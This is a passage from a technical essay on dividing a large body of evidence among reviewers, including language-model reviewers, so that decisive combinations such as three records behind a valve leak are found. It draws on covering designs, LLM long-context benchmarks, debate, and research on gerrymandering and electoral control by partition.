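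The formula also shows how much copying an organiser can avoid by knowing which pairs might matter. One example is finding pairs of binary strings that differ in exactly one place. There are about a million strings of 20 digits. If each reducer has room for 1,024 strings, bringing every pair together takes 1,025 copies of each string. Bringing together only the pairs that differ in one place takes two copies of each. One copy goes to a reducer with the strings that share its first ten digits, and the other goes to a reducer with the strings that share its last ten. Two strings that differ in one digit have the same first half or the same last half, so they meet at one of these reducers.

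Records also vary in length, from a single sensor reading to a long manual. Afrati, Dolev and colleagues (2015), in *Assignment Problems of Different-Sized Inputs in MapReduce*, prove that finding the best plan for records of different sizes is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. If no record fills more than half a cluster, a simple method is to pack the records into bins of half the cluster's capacity and read every pair of bins together. They show that this takes at most about four times the minimum reading. A record that fills more than half a cluster adds a lot of reading, because it must still be read with every other record and leaves little room for them.

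### Software faults and covering arrays

Covering every pair is useful only if decisive sets are usually small. Software testers face a similar question because some programs fail only when several settings occur together. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes. The paper calls the number of conditions needed to trigger a failure its interaction number, which is two here.

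Testers use a *covering array*, a table of tests in which every combination of values for any two inputs (or three, or more) occurs at least once. A program with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, but each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 190 pairs of values. Covering every pair takes at least 100 tests, and one tool did it with 180. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every combination of values for any four inputs would take around 20,000 tests.

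The data on interaction numbers come from several kinds of software. Among recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs would have found 97% of the faults, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. In a NASA spacecraft's planning software, testing all pairs revealed over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of others. A later article by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reports that testing pairs can find between 50% and 97% of faults, depending on the study. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the pattern the interaction rule. According to its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, and larger numbers of factors cause progressively fewer. NIST has not seen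 a failure that involved more than six.

It is tempting to conclude that decisive sets of evidence also rarely have more than six items, but I doubt that the number transfers.

The leak required only two conditions, seals from batch B and a line above 60°C, so a tester who tried every pair of settings would have triggered it. Proving the cause from documents takes three records, because investigators also need the supplier's notice to connect the batch with the temperature. A document that stated two of these facts would reduce the number to two. The size of a decisive set depends on how people recorded the facts as well as on how many causes there were.

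The software figures may also be too low. In the medical study, only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough information to count the conditions, and failures with many conditions are probably harder to reproduce and describe. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well when a failure depends on a sequence of events, and many inquiries investigate such sequences.

Even if the distribution were the same, covering combinations would take more work for evidence than for software. The number of software tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, because every test uses all of them. A cluster contains only a small part of the corpus, so doubling the corpus to 2,000 records raises the minimum for pairs from 420 rounds to 1,640. The software data give some support to covering pairs before triples, but they don't justify assuming that larger combinations are irrelevant.

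### Cheaper partial overlap

An organiser who can't have every record read 24 times can still arrange for the most useful ones to be read together. NIST uses the term *combinatorial coverage* for the share of combinations that a set of tests includes, and the same measure works for clusters. But the share alone is a poor measure of a plan's value, since some pairs are much more likely to matter than others.

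Putting the same core items in every cluster guarantees that each core item is read with every other item, and that any two core items are read with every possible third. This suits general information, such as safety notices, that case files leave out. Suppose the plant sorts its records into 20 case files, one for each line, and has ten supplier notices. Adding all ten notices to every file increases the total reading by 19%. The file for line 4 already has the seal record and the sensor reading, so adding the notices gives its reviewer all three valve records. The organiser has to recognise supplier notices as general information, but doesn't have to know about batch B.

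The core can't grow very large, because it takes up space in every cluster. If half of each 50-record cluster is core, only 25 places are left for other records, and covering the remaining 975 takes 39 rounds.

Soft membership puts a borderline item in two clusters, so if a fifth of the records go in a second cluster, the reading increases by 20%. The second cluster is usually close to the first in subject, though, so the seal record would probably go with other valve repairs rather than with the supplier's notice. Adding topic groups to similarity clusters also helped only a little in the MuSiQue test. Two groupings add more if they use unrelated features, such as the line in one and the supplier in the other, for the same reason that sorting the binary strings by each half works.

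Overlapping clusters can also be built around shared names. If only a few records mention batch B, they can form one cluster. If 300 records mention line 4, they don't fit in one cluster of 50, and reading every pair together takes at least 42 rounds. Database researchers call a value that occurs in very many records a *heavy hitter*. Suppose 60 of the 300 are maintenance records and 240 are sensor logs, and the organiser wants only to compare the two types. The organiser can split the maintenance records into three groups of 20 and the logs into eight groups of 30, then read each maintenance group with each log group in 24 rounds. Afrati, Dolev and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which every item on one list must be read with every item on another.

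### From being in the same cluster to being noticed

A covering design guarantees only that some reviewer has both records. The students comparing drugs knew to check every pair for a side effect that was more common among patients who took both drugs, but the reviewer of a mixed cluster doesn't know what kind of link to look for.

Experiments with language models show that reading many items together can help or hinder. In *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently*, Trummer (2025) had GPT-4 look for contradictions between 10 statements by executives and 100 short emails, a task loosely based on the Enron investigation. Giving the model batches of statements and emails instead of one pair at a time cut the running time from 435 seconds to three. It also almost doubled the F1 score, which combines the share of real contradictions found with the share of reported ones that were real.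 Trummer suggests that the model recognised contradictions better when it saw more statements. Matching each text to the one with the most similar embedding found no contradictions.

On two other tasks, batching slightly lowered the quality of the results. The emails and statements also came from templates of about 15 tokens, and the prompt told the model to look for contradictions, so the test was much easier than finding the cause of a leak. *SEMA-SQL* (2026), which describes a database system that uses language models, warns that complex reasoning gets worse when one prompt contains too many pairs. That system uses moderate-sized batches as a compromise.

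If a reviewer who has both records notices the link with probability *d*, the link is noticed in at least one of *λ* independent meetings with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*λ*</sup>. At *d* = 0.5, five meetings are needed to pass 95%. The organiser needs a design in which every pair shares at least *λ* clusters. *New lower bounds for t-coverings* (2017) gives the corresponding version of the Schönheim bound. For pairs, each item needs at least *λ*(*N* − 1)/(*s* − 1) readings, rounded up, which is 102 for five meetings in clusters of 50. Repeating the affine plane five times takes 120 readings per item.

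| Chance of noticing the link | Meetings needed for 95% | Readings with repeated affine planes | Readings with random partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 24 | 60 |
| 90% | 2 | 48 | 67 |
| 50% | 5 | 120 | 121 |
| 10% | 29 | 696 | 610 |

The advantage of the design disappears as reviewers become less reliable. Random partitions often bring the same items together more than once. These repeat meetings are wasted if reviewers are perfect but useful if reviewers often miss links, and in the last row the random partitions do better because their clusters are slightly fuller. An organiser should therefore test how often reviewers notice a planted link before putting effort into the design.

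Smaller clusters take more readings to cover every pair once, but they may be worth it if they make links easier to see. Suppose reviewers notice a link half the time in clusters of 50 and 90% of the time in clusters of 25. With the smaller clusters, each pair needs to be read together only twice instead of five times, so the minimum falls from 102 readings per record to 84.

Reviewers will also report links that aren't real. If they do so for one pair in 1,000, a single pass over all 499,500 pairs produces about 500 false leads, and five passes produce about 2,500. But if the upper-level judge considers only links that reviewers reported in at least two of the five passes, about five false leads remain, and a real link that reviewers notice half the time still has an 81% chance of getting through. This assumes mistakes in different passes are independent. Five copies of one model may mistake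 the same coincidence for a link every time, so the organiser would do better to use different models or instructions for each pass.

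## Finding links between clusters after the first round

Covering designs and random shuffles fix the clusters before anyone has read a record, so they have to allow for every combination. After one round of reading, the organiser can focus the next round on combinations that now look plausible.

Letting the judge go back to the reviewers could greatly increase the chance of finding all three valve records. If each report keeps five of 50 records at random, all three reach the judge with probability 0.1%. But if the judge can go back, one of the three may be enough to start a search for the others, and at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If each record has only a 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 6%, compared with eight in a million for all three. The 27% and 6% are upper limits on the chance of finding all three, because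 someone still has to ask the right question about the record that got through.

### Reports that list open conditions

One way to prompt that question is to change the report form. Reviewers report their findings and also list any facts that nothing in their cluster explains, and any *open conditions*, statements that would matter if something outside the cluster were true. The judge combines the lists and sends them to all 20 reviewers, who check their own records against them and report any matches.

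In the leak inquiry, the reviewer of the supplier correspondence would write that batch B seals fail above 60°C, and that this matters if the plant fitted any on a hotter line. This reviewer can state that condition without having heard of valve V12, because the supplier's warning implies it. In the second round, the reviewer of the maintenance logs reports that V12 on line 4 has had batch B seals since March, and the reviewer of the sensor logs reports that line 4 ran at 70°C. They can find these records in the second round even if neither seemed important in the first.

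Suppose the 20 reports contain 100 open conditions. Checking them takes one more reading of the corpus, so reviewers read each record twice in total, compared with 24 times for the affine plane. Checking 100 conditions against 1,000 records takes 100,000 comparisons, about a fifth of the number of pairs of records.

The method works best for records that state a limit or a warning, such as safety notices, technical standards and contracts. A seal change has no obvious condition attached, so its reviewer would have to ask whether anyone knows anything about batch B, and would have just as much reason to ask about every other part in the log. If each answer raises a new question, every step also needs another reading of the corpus. The method fails on the two coins unless someone tells the reviewers the hypothesis, because nothing about one coin suggests looking for another.

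There is some evidence that the form of a report matters. *ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree-structured version of MapReduce for answering questions about long documents. It cuts the document into chunks, arranges each chunk under headings and subheadings, and groups similar sections under summaries, much as RAPTOR does. To save work, it can first discard chunks that a search rates as irrelevant to the question. A language model then works up the tree. At each node it reports the key facts, its reasoning, an answer and its confidence, and it reconciles the reports of neighbouring nodes before passing them up.

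On 100 multiple-choice questions about texts averaging 184,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 45% when given the whole text (cut to fit where necessary), 85% with ToM, and 72% with LongAgent, a system in which separate agents read the chunks and a leader works with them over several rounds to settle the answer. Across the five models tested, ToM scored an average of 7.4 percentage points higher than LongAgent. On the multi-hop questions in MuSiQue, the average lead was only 2.5 points, and one model did slightly worse with ToM. Removing the confidence field lowered the MuSiQue score by 8 points, more than the average difference between the two systems.

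Confidence helps the model choose between conflicting reports. It wouldn't help with the leak, where the reports agree that there is nothing to report. None of the four fields is for recording open conditions, either. Guo and colleagues also concede that discarding chunks at the start may remove intermediate facts that a multi-step inference needs.

### Joining the reports in a graph

A program can also look for the links. Each reviewer's report includes a list of short claims, each connecting two named things. The program merges the lists into one graph, finds paths that pass through several clusters, and sends the original records behind each path to a new reviewer. The organiser can form the initial clusters in any way, whereas GraphRAG uses a graph to form its groups.

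The table shows what the three reports must contain for the valve records to meet under each method.

| Cluster | With open conditions | With a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier correspondence | First round: batch B fails above 60°C, which matters if the plant fitted it on a hotter line | Batch B fails above 60°C |
| Maintenance logs | Second round: V12 on line 4 has batch B seals | V12 has seals from batch B; V12 is on line 4 |
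| Sensor logs | Second round: line 4 ran at 70°C | Line 4 ran at 70°C |

The path in the graph runs from 60°C through batch B, valve V12 and line 4 to 70°C. The program doesn't have to match 60°C with 70°C, because both lead to valve V12, and the new reviewer can see that 70 is more than 60.

However, this works only if the first reports contain all three claims, so reviewers have to index everything in their clusters, including routine seal changes. A language model can do this, but a person probably wouldn't. The program then has too many paths to choose from. If 300 records mention line 4, a path from the supplier's notice through the seal record continues to 299 others, and reading them all takes six clusters of 50. Other batches and lines add more paths. The program could favour rare names, since two records that share a batch number are more likely to be related than two that share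 a production line, but it would still miss the connection if the supplier wrote "lot B".

### A second partition built around hypotheses

After the first round, the judge can list the explanations that the reports suggest and have the organiser build a new cluster for each by searching the whole corpus for records that could support or undermine it. A reviewer then reads the records in each cluster together. With ten explanations and 50 records for each, the second round takes 500 readings, half as many as the first.

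This is a good way to find evidence that undercuts a conclusion, such as the calibration log that discredits a laboratory's finding. Once the judge sees how much depends on the finding, the organiser can collect everything about the instrument, including the log.

For the leak, the method works if somebody proposes that a seal failed, which is a fairly obvious guess when a valve leaks. The new cluster would then contain the history of V12's seals, supplier notices about seals, and the operating conditions on line 4. But if the first reports mention only the pump and a worn gasket, the second round will cover the pump and gasket in more depth. The organiser should therefore reserve a few clusters for unexplained facts.

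The new reviewer may also count the same evidence twice. The technician's note about vibration may have prompted the pump explanation, and a search for records about the pump will return that note and its three copies. The reviewer needs to know which records prompted the explanation and whether they have a common origin.

### Going back to the original records

The judge may need only one missing fact, in which case a follow-up query takes less work than a new cluster. *A-MapReduce* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a system that fills in large tables from web searches. A manager model divides the rows among search agents, which work in parallel, and then merges their partial tables. If the merged table is incomplete, the manager starts a small repair round to find the missing entries.

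An empty cell shows the manager what to ask for, but an inquiry usually has no such table. The organiser could create one with a row for each component on line 4 and columns for its batch, rated temperature and actual temperature. If the cell for the rated temperature of V12's seals were empty, the organiser would query the supplier correspondence. The organiser would have to know that components have temperature limits, but wouldn't have to suspect the seals.

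In recursive systems, the model controls what is read again. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the whole corpus as a variable in a programming environment. The main model starts with only the question and basic facts such as the text's length. It writes code to search the text, split it and send pieces to other copies of a model, and it stores their answers in new variables. Only a short part of any printed output enters the main model's context, so it can work on far more text than it could read at once. It can change its plan after each step, and it stops when it has set a final answer. The *depth* is the number of levels of calls allowed. At depth 1 the main model can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can also make calls.

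They tested GPT-5 as the main model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls, on three tasks that are useful here:

- BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers require several documents. The system gets 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million tokens in all, which include the ones it needs.
- OOLONG has questions about totals and frequencies in a long list of short texts, so nearly every line counts.
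- OOLONG-Pairs has questions for which nearly every pair of entries matters.

The first two columns of scores are percentages, and the last is an F1 score out of 100.

| System | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (text too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent (OpenCode) with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
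| Recursive, no calls to other models | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

BrowseComp-Plus is the closest to the leak inquiry. Systems that could go back to the original documents did much better than one that kept only summaries, though probably partly because a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries. The recursive system at depth 1 cost an average of $0.99 per question, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would cost $1.50 to $2.75, so the system evidently found the right documents without reading most of the others closely. But each question described what to look for, and an inquiry into an unexplained leak starts with much less information.

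The OOLONG-Pairs result is impressive for a similar reason. A system can have a model label each entry once and then use ordinary code to compare every pair of labels, which takes almost no time. The system must first know which labels matter. If someone told the system to compare each seal's temperature limit with the temperature of its line, it would probably find the fault quickly.

### Adding up many small facts

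The evidence in *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is mostly additive, like the hospitals' counts of a side effect, so the benchmark doesn't measure the search for a decisive set. The researchers designed the tasks so that each step is easy but the model has to combine a great many of them. One part of the benchmark uses collections of short texts, such as messages that are either spam or not. A typical question is which label is the most common, or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. The other part uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about dice rolls and spells.

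Most of the models tested scored below 50% on texts of 128,000 tokens. To find out why, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label for every short text. This raised their scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was in finding and combining the relevant entries. Some models also ran out of space or stopped without answering. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while the newer GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% right. OpenAI and its rivals have since released stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date.

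In an experiment with the game transcripts, GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it could take up to five steps of keyword search and calculation than when it read one or two whole transcripts of about 55,000 tokens each. Most questions depended on dozens of details, and a few searches can't collect them all. Follow-up queries are therefore better suited to finding a small set of decisive items than a pattern across many items.

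Later tests of recursive systems have had mixed results. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried to reproduce the OOLONG result with two other models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 appeared to improve from 0% alone to 42.1% at depth 1, but the 0% came from answers in the wrong format, and its score fell to 33.7% at depth 2. Wang ran each condition once, on only 20 questions with texts of at most 65,536 tokens. According to *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), recursion often does worse than the model alone on texts below 131,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also saw a score fall with depth. Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0% on OOLONG at depth 1 and 26.0% at depth 2. They blame its frequent programming errors, which spread through the extra calls.

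Longer texts favour such systems more. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) cites results for GPT-5 on 199 OOLONG questions averaging 629,000 tokens each. GPT-5 scored 59.2% with the full text in its prompt, 64.4% as a recursive language model and 71.8% as a coding agent. Access to the original text seems to matter more than the recursive design.

None of these systems has a good way to decide when to stop. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) points out that a recursive language model keeps its intermediate results in an unstructured buffer and has no stopping rule based on the structure of the search. In the leak inquiry, the model could find the vibrating pump, accept it as the cause and never look at the seals.

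### Debate as a search method

A debate gives the debaters a reason to keep looking for links between clusters. As in the experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters in the upper-level round could have access to all the evidence even if the judge doesn't. A debater who finds the three valve records can show them to the judge, who needs about 15 minutes to read them.

This is especially useful against a claim that no decisive combination exists. Proving such a claim by inspection would require checking every pair, all 166 million triples and every larger set. A single example refutes it, so defending the claim is risky if the opponent can search. This also fixes the failed debate about the 20 clusters, because the opponent can now reply with records from three of them instead of having to attack one true sub-claim.

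The debaters need access to the original records, since reports that omit the seal change don't help them. They also need to find the set. The BrowseComp-Plus results suggest that AI systems can find a few related documents among 1,000 when they know what they are looking for. The search should be much easier when names lead from one record to the next, as in the valve example, than it is for the coins. Sometimes neither debater can find the decisive records or the flaw in a bad argument, and then the judge learns much less.

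The incentive to reveal evidence depends on how the organiser words the question. Suppose Alice argues that the pump caused the leak and Bob argues that a gasket did. Neither gains by revealing the problem with the seals, because doing so would show that both are wrong. But if Bob only has to show that the pump was not the cause, he can win by presenting the three records.

A debater with access to everything can also find coincidences. If only one triple in a million looks convincing by chance, 1,000 records still contain about 166 convincing triples that mean nothing. The judge sees only the triple the debater chose, not the millions the debater passed over. One protection is to let the opponent search too. If Alice can produce equally convincing triples for four other causes, the judge knows such triples are easy to find. The judge can also ask for a test that played no part in the search.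 For example, if heat destroyed the seals on V12, other batch B seals on hot lines should show damage.

A failed search is stronger evidence that no decisive set exists when the debater would have been likely to find one. Suppose there is an even chance that a decisive set exists, and a debater would find it 80% of the time. If the debater finds nothing, the probability that it exists falls to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. If the debater would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls to 44%. The organiser could estimate the success rate by planting a few known sets in old cases and counting how many the debaters find.

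### Keeping reviewers apart or letting them talk

Most of these methods require some exchange between clusters, but there are good reasons to limit it. Suppose five reviewers answer the same question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If the other four copy the first, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, even though the reviewers appear unanimous.

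*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that keeps its debates separate so that early claims don't crowd out different ones, since groups of models tend to converge on the most obvious faults. Five AI critics look for unacknowledged weaknesses in a scientific paper's scope, methods, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each critic makes a claim with a supporting quotation, a model acting for the paper's authors replies, and the critic revises or withdraws the claim. A moderator then decides whether the claim stands and whether to pursue a more specific version. The critics see none of each other's claims until a final panel reviews them all.

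They also note that two critics working in isolation may find the same problem from different angles, and that a critic may put a problem in the wrong category. The panel, a single model that considers all five perspectives, is meant to correct this. Of 908 claims, it endorsed 56% unchanged, merged 19% across categories, reduced the severity of 17%, moved 8% to another category and rejected two claims.

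On 100 test papers, the system's ten best claims covered 36.1% of the known weaknesses, and 40.3% of its claims matched one. For a single critic reasoning step by step, the figures were 32.6% and 22.5%. Removing the panel lowered the full system's figures to 34.0% and 34.6%. The results support using specialised critics and a final review, but they don't show that isolating the critics helped, because no reported comparison let the same five critics communicate.

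The design also avoids the main problem with a partition. The critics have different points of view, but each reads the whole paper, so any of them could in principle notice two passages that matter only together. If each critic had only a fifth of the paper, the panel could do little to restore a lost connection, because it can endorse, merge, downgrade, reclassify or reject a claim but can't make a new one from two facts that different critics left out.

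The case for exchange is strongest when each participant has something that the others need. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on programming tasks with a shared log. An agent could post a fact or a failed approach, with its evidence and the conditions under which it applied, and the others could use it immediately. On ten long tasks using GPT-6 Astra, two agents with a shared log scored 85.0% and a single agent scored 71.7%. With Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 93.3% and 81.7%.

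Scores were three to four points lower with four agents than with two. Mao and colleagues explain that each of the four agents built less of its own solution and took more from the others, so a defect in one shared result could spoil several solutions. Programmers can run tests to find such defects, but an inquiry has no comparable way to catch a mistaken claim that the pump was vibrating, and the mistake could spread to all 20 reports.

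The argument for independent errors holds only if each reviewer can answer the question alone. With the valve records in three clusters, independent reviewers would all correctly report that they found no cause, so a vote among them could not identify it. In the hidden-profile experiments, the agents gained far more from sharing all their facts than they could have lost by influencing one another.

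Exchanging facts is also safer than exchanging conclusions. A reviewer who learns that batch B fails above 60°C can check that against the maintenance logs, but hearing that most colleagues blame the pump gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. I would therefore have reviewers submit their first reports independently and keep those reports unchanged. They could then share facts, open conditions and the original records, but not conclusions. If a reviewer later changed their mind, the judge could compare their two reports to see which new record led to the change.

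## When an interested party controls the partition

Random shuffles, covering designs and follow-up searches rely on whoever divides the records wanting to find the cause of the leak. Suppose the job goes to a maintenance manager who already suspects the seals but would prefer the inquiry to blame the pump. The manager could influence the clusters by assigning records to them directly, by choosing the grouping rule or the number of clusters, or by writing records to suit a rule they already know.

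### Choosing the clusters

The manager can keep the three valve records apart with almost no effort by putting them in three different clusters, without knowing anything about the other 997 records. An opponent who inspects the clusters will see nothing odd, because sorting by document type also separates the three. In a single round the manager gains little over chance, since a fair shuffle fails to bring all three together 99.8% of the time. The manager gains much more when the inquiry repeats the reading. Over 60 fair shuffles, a given pair has a 95% chance of landing in the same cluster at least once, but a manager who chooses all 60 partitions can keep that pair apart every time.

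Control over the clusters is more powerful when the final judge counts verdicts. Suppose 81 items each count either for or against the pump explanation, and the organiser divides them into nine clusters of nine. Each reviewer reports which side has more items, and the judge follows the majority of the nine reports. Only 25 items (31%) support the explanation, but the manager can place them like this:

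| Clusters | Items for | Items against | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clusters | 5 each | 4 each | For |
| Four clusters | 0 each | 9 each | Against |
| Total | 25 | 56 | For, by 5 to 4 |

In gerrymandering, a party does this by drawing electoral districts so that it wins many of them narrowly and loses a few by large margins.

A minority of 25 supporting items is very unlikely to win by chance. Because 25 is the minimum needed, exactly five must land in each of five clusters. There are 126 ways to pick the five clusters and 126 ways to pick five places in each, which gives 126<sup>6</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, winning arrangements. The 25 items can occupy about 5.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> sets of places, so the chance is about 1 in 130 million. The chance rises quickly as the minority grows.

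| Supporting items out of 81 | Share | Chance of winning under a random partition |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 1 in 130 million |
| 30 | 37% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 35 | 43% | 1 in 34 |

An opponent who sees only the nine verdicts sees a close result. If each report also gives its count, the opponent can add the counts to get 25 to 56. They will probably then ask why one side won five clusters by one item each and lost the other four without winning any items. Reporting the counts is therefore an easy safeguard whenever items can be added up.

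### Choosing the rule or the number of clusters

There are about 10<sup>65</sup> ways to divide 81 items into nine clusters of nine. A manager who may only choose a rule, such as sorting by date or by source, has far fewer options, but a few may be enough to change the answer. Sorting the leak records by document type hides the cause, while sorting them by production line and adding the supplier notices to every file reveals it. Both rules are respectable, and an opponent who sees only the chosen one can't tell that the other would have given a different answer without trying it.

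The number of clusters and levels also affects the outcome. If a reviewer reads all 81 items together, a claim supported by 25 of them loses. If the organiser instead has the items read in threes, combines the verdicts in threes, and repeats this until one verdict is left, a claim can win with 16 supporting items (20%), because each of the four levels needs only two out of three. If clusters may differ in size, five supporting items are enough, because the organiser can give each its own cluster and spread the other 76 items over four others.

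An organiser who can redraw a random partition in private can still choose one that suits them. With 35 supporting items, a single shuffle favours the minority 2.9% of the time, but an organiser who makes 100 shuffles has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The partition the opponent sees would still have come from a fair shuffle.

### Writing items for a known rule

The manager may know how the partition will work without having any say in it. Lev and Lewenberg (2019), in *Reverse Gerrymandering*, study a related case where the divisions of a company or market are fixed and people move between them to gain influence. Someone who writes records can similarly affect which ones end up together, through their wording if the organiser groups by wording, or through their choice of names if the organiser groups by shared names.

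An opponent who checks the partition will find that the organiser followed the rule exactly. Any trace of manipulation is in the records, and it is usually ambiguous. For example, a supplier who writes "lot B" where the plant writes "batch B" may just have a different convention.

Random assignment removes the effect of wording but not the effect of quantity. With 56 items against the pump, an author who adds 32 supporting records to the existing 25 has a majority of the corpus and no longer needs any particular arrangement. One way to produce the extra records is a false split, which divides one observation among several records.

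### When regrouping reverses a comparison

Reporting the counts isn't always enough. Suppose the inquiry is using 200 inspection records to find out whether batch B seals fail more often than batch C seals. The table shows the same invented records under two partitions.

| Partition | Cluster | Batch B failures | Batch C failures | Worse batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By temperature | Cool lines | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | B |
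| By temperature | Hot lines | 5 of 10 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | B |
| By building | North | 7 of 50 (14%) | 16 of 50 (32%) | C |
| By building | South | 7 of 50 (14%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | C |
| None | All records | 14 of 100 (14%) | 33 of 100 (33%) | C |

This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a comparison gives one result in every group and the opposite result when the groups are combined. Here the reviewers are unanimous under either partition, so requiring a large majority of reports would offer no protection.

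Adding up the counts misleadingly makes batch C look worse, because the plant put most of its batch C seals on hot lines, where seals of both kinds fail more often. A fairer comparison, between seals on lines of similar temperature, shows that batch B is worse. The clusters in a random partition would usually resemble the whole corpus, so they would also make batch C look worse. An honest opponent has to know that temperature matters and that the plant didn't distribute the batches evenly. If the only reports are by building, nothing in them suggests either fact.

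### Control by partition in elections

Voting researchers have analysed how hard it is to find a partition that produces a desired result. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1987), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick consider a chair who knows how everyone will vote and divides the voters into two committees. Each committee chooses a nominee, and then all the voters choose between the nominees. In an inquiry, items of evidence would take the place of voters, and explanations the place of candidates.

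The final vote makes this model safer than partitioned reading, because every voter takes part again, whereas an upper-level judge has only the reports. The chair can still change the outcome. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014), in *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, give an example with 14 votes and two committees of equal size. Put in terms of the plant, six records favour the gasket, five the pump and three an operator's mistake:

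| Committee | Pump | Gasket | Operator | Nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 0 | Pump |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 3 | None, because of the tie |

If a tied committee sends nobody forward, the pump has no rival in the final, even though the gasket had more support overall.

Bartholdi and colleagues call a voting rule *immune* if the chair can never make a losing candidate win in this way. Otherwise, it is *vulnerable* if a fast method can always tell whether a suitable partition exists, and *resistant* if the problem is NP-complete and so has no known fast method. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) extended the analysis to a chair who only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning, and compared three rules. *Plurality* elects the candidate with the most first choices. A *Condorcet* winner beats every other candidate in a two-way contest. *Approval*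 voting lets each voter approve any number of candidates, much as one record may be consistent with several explanations.

| Rule | Making a chosen candidate win | Blocking a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, tied candidates eliminated | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Plurality, tied candidates all go forward | Resistant | Resistant |
| Condorcet | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Approval, with either treatment of ties | Resistant | Vulnerable |

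None of the three is immune to control by dividing the voters. Under plurality, the tie rule makes a large difference. If tied candidates are eliminated, each committee has at most one nominee, so a program can quickly check every possible pair of nominees. If tied candidates advance, any group of candidates might reach the final.

The last column matters most for an interested party who only wants to avoid blame. The seal supplier doesn't care whether the inquiry names the pump or the gasket, as long as it doesn't name the seals. Condorcet and approval voting give no computational protection against a party with this aim.

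Only some restrictions on the partition help against rigging. Erdélyi and colleagues prove that plurality with elimination remains vulnerable when the committees must be of equal size or when there is any fixed number of them. It becomes resistant when certain voters must stay together, such as everyone in one apartment building. A rule that keeps all items from one evidence root in the same cluster is a restriction of this kind, so it may make rigging harder as well as prevent double counting.

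### Why computational hardness is weak protection

A problem can be NP-complete because of a few hard cases even if most cases are easy. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't conclude that typical elections are hard to control, and that what counts as a large enough election is an empirical question.

Rothe and Schend (2012), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, tested how often a program could find a partition that worked in random elections with between 4 and 128 voters and as many candidates. They generated 500 elections of each size and gave the program ten minutes per search on an ordinary computer. For plurality voting in which tied candidates advance, which is resistant in theory, the program blocked a candidate in 55% to 100% of elections, depending on the size, when votes were independent. When two-thirds of the voters followed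 one of two standard rankings, it succeeded in 15% to 59%. Making a chosen candidate win was much harder, with success rates of at most 54% when votes were independent and 13% when they were not. Searches that ran out of time counted as failures, so the true proportions could be higher.

Real evidence also has structure that can make the search easier. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) shows that many hardness results disappear when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a scale and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite. Evidence about how hot a line ran might behave like this, because a record that suggests 70°C fits 65°C better than 40°C.

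Sorting by time restricts the clusters to consecutive stretches, as if the records were points along a path. Bentert, Koana and Niedermeier (2021), in *The Complexity of Gerrymandering Over Graphs*, prove that finding the best districts is NP-hard in general even on a path, but easy on trees, which include paths, when there are only two parties. This hardness would therefore not protect an inquiry that has narrowed the question to two explanations.

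*Gerrymandering* (2019) studies the problem of finding the smallest change to an existing partition that makes a favoured option win. It shows that most versions of the problem are NP-complete and concludes that district elections are quite robust against manipulators with limited computing power, though many versions become easy when the number of districts or the size of the permitted change is fixed. In *Divide and Conquer*, Lewenberg and Lev also prove a geographic version NP-complete, but they wrote a simple greedy algorithm for it and ran it on data from the 2015 Israeli and British elections.

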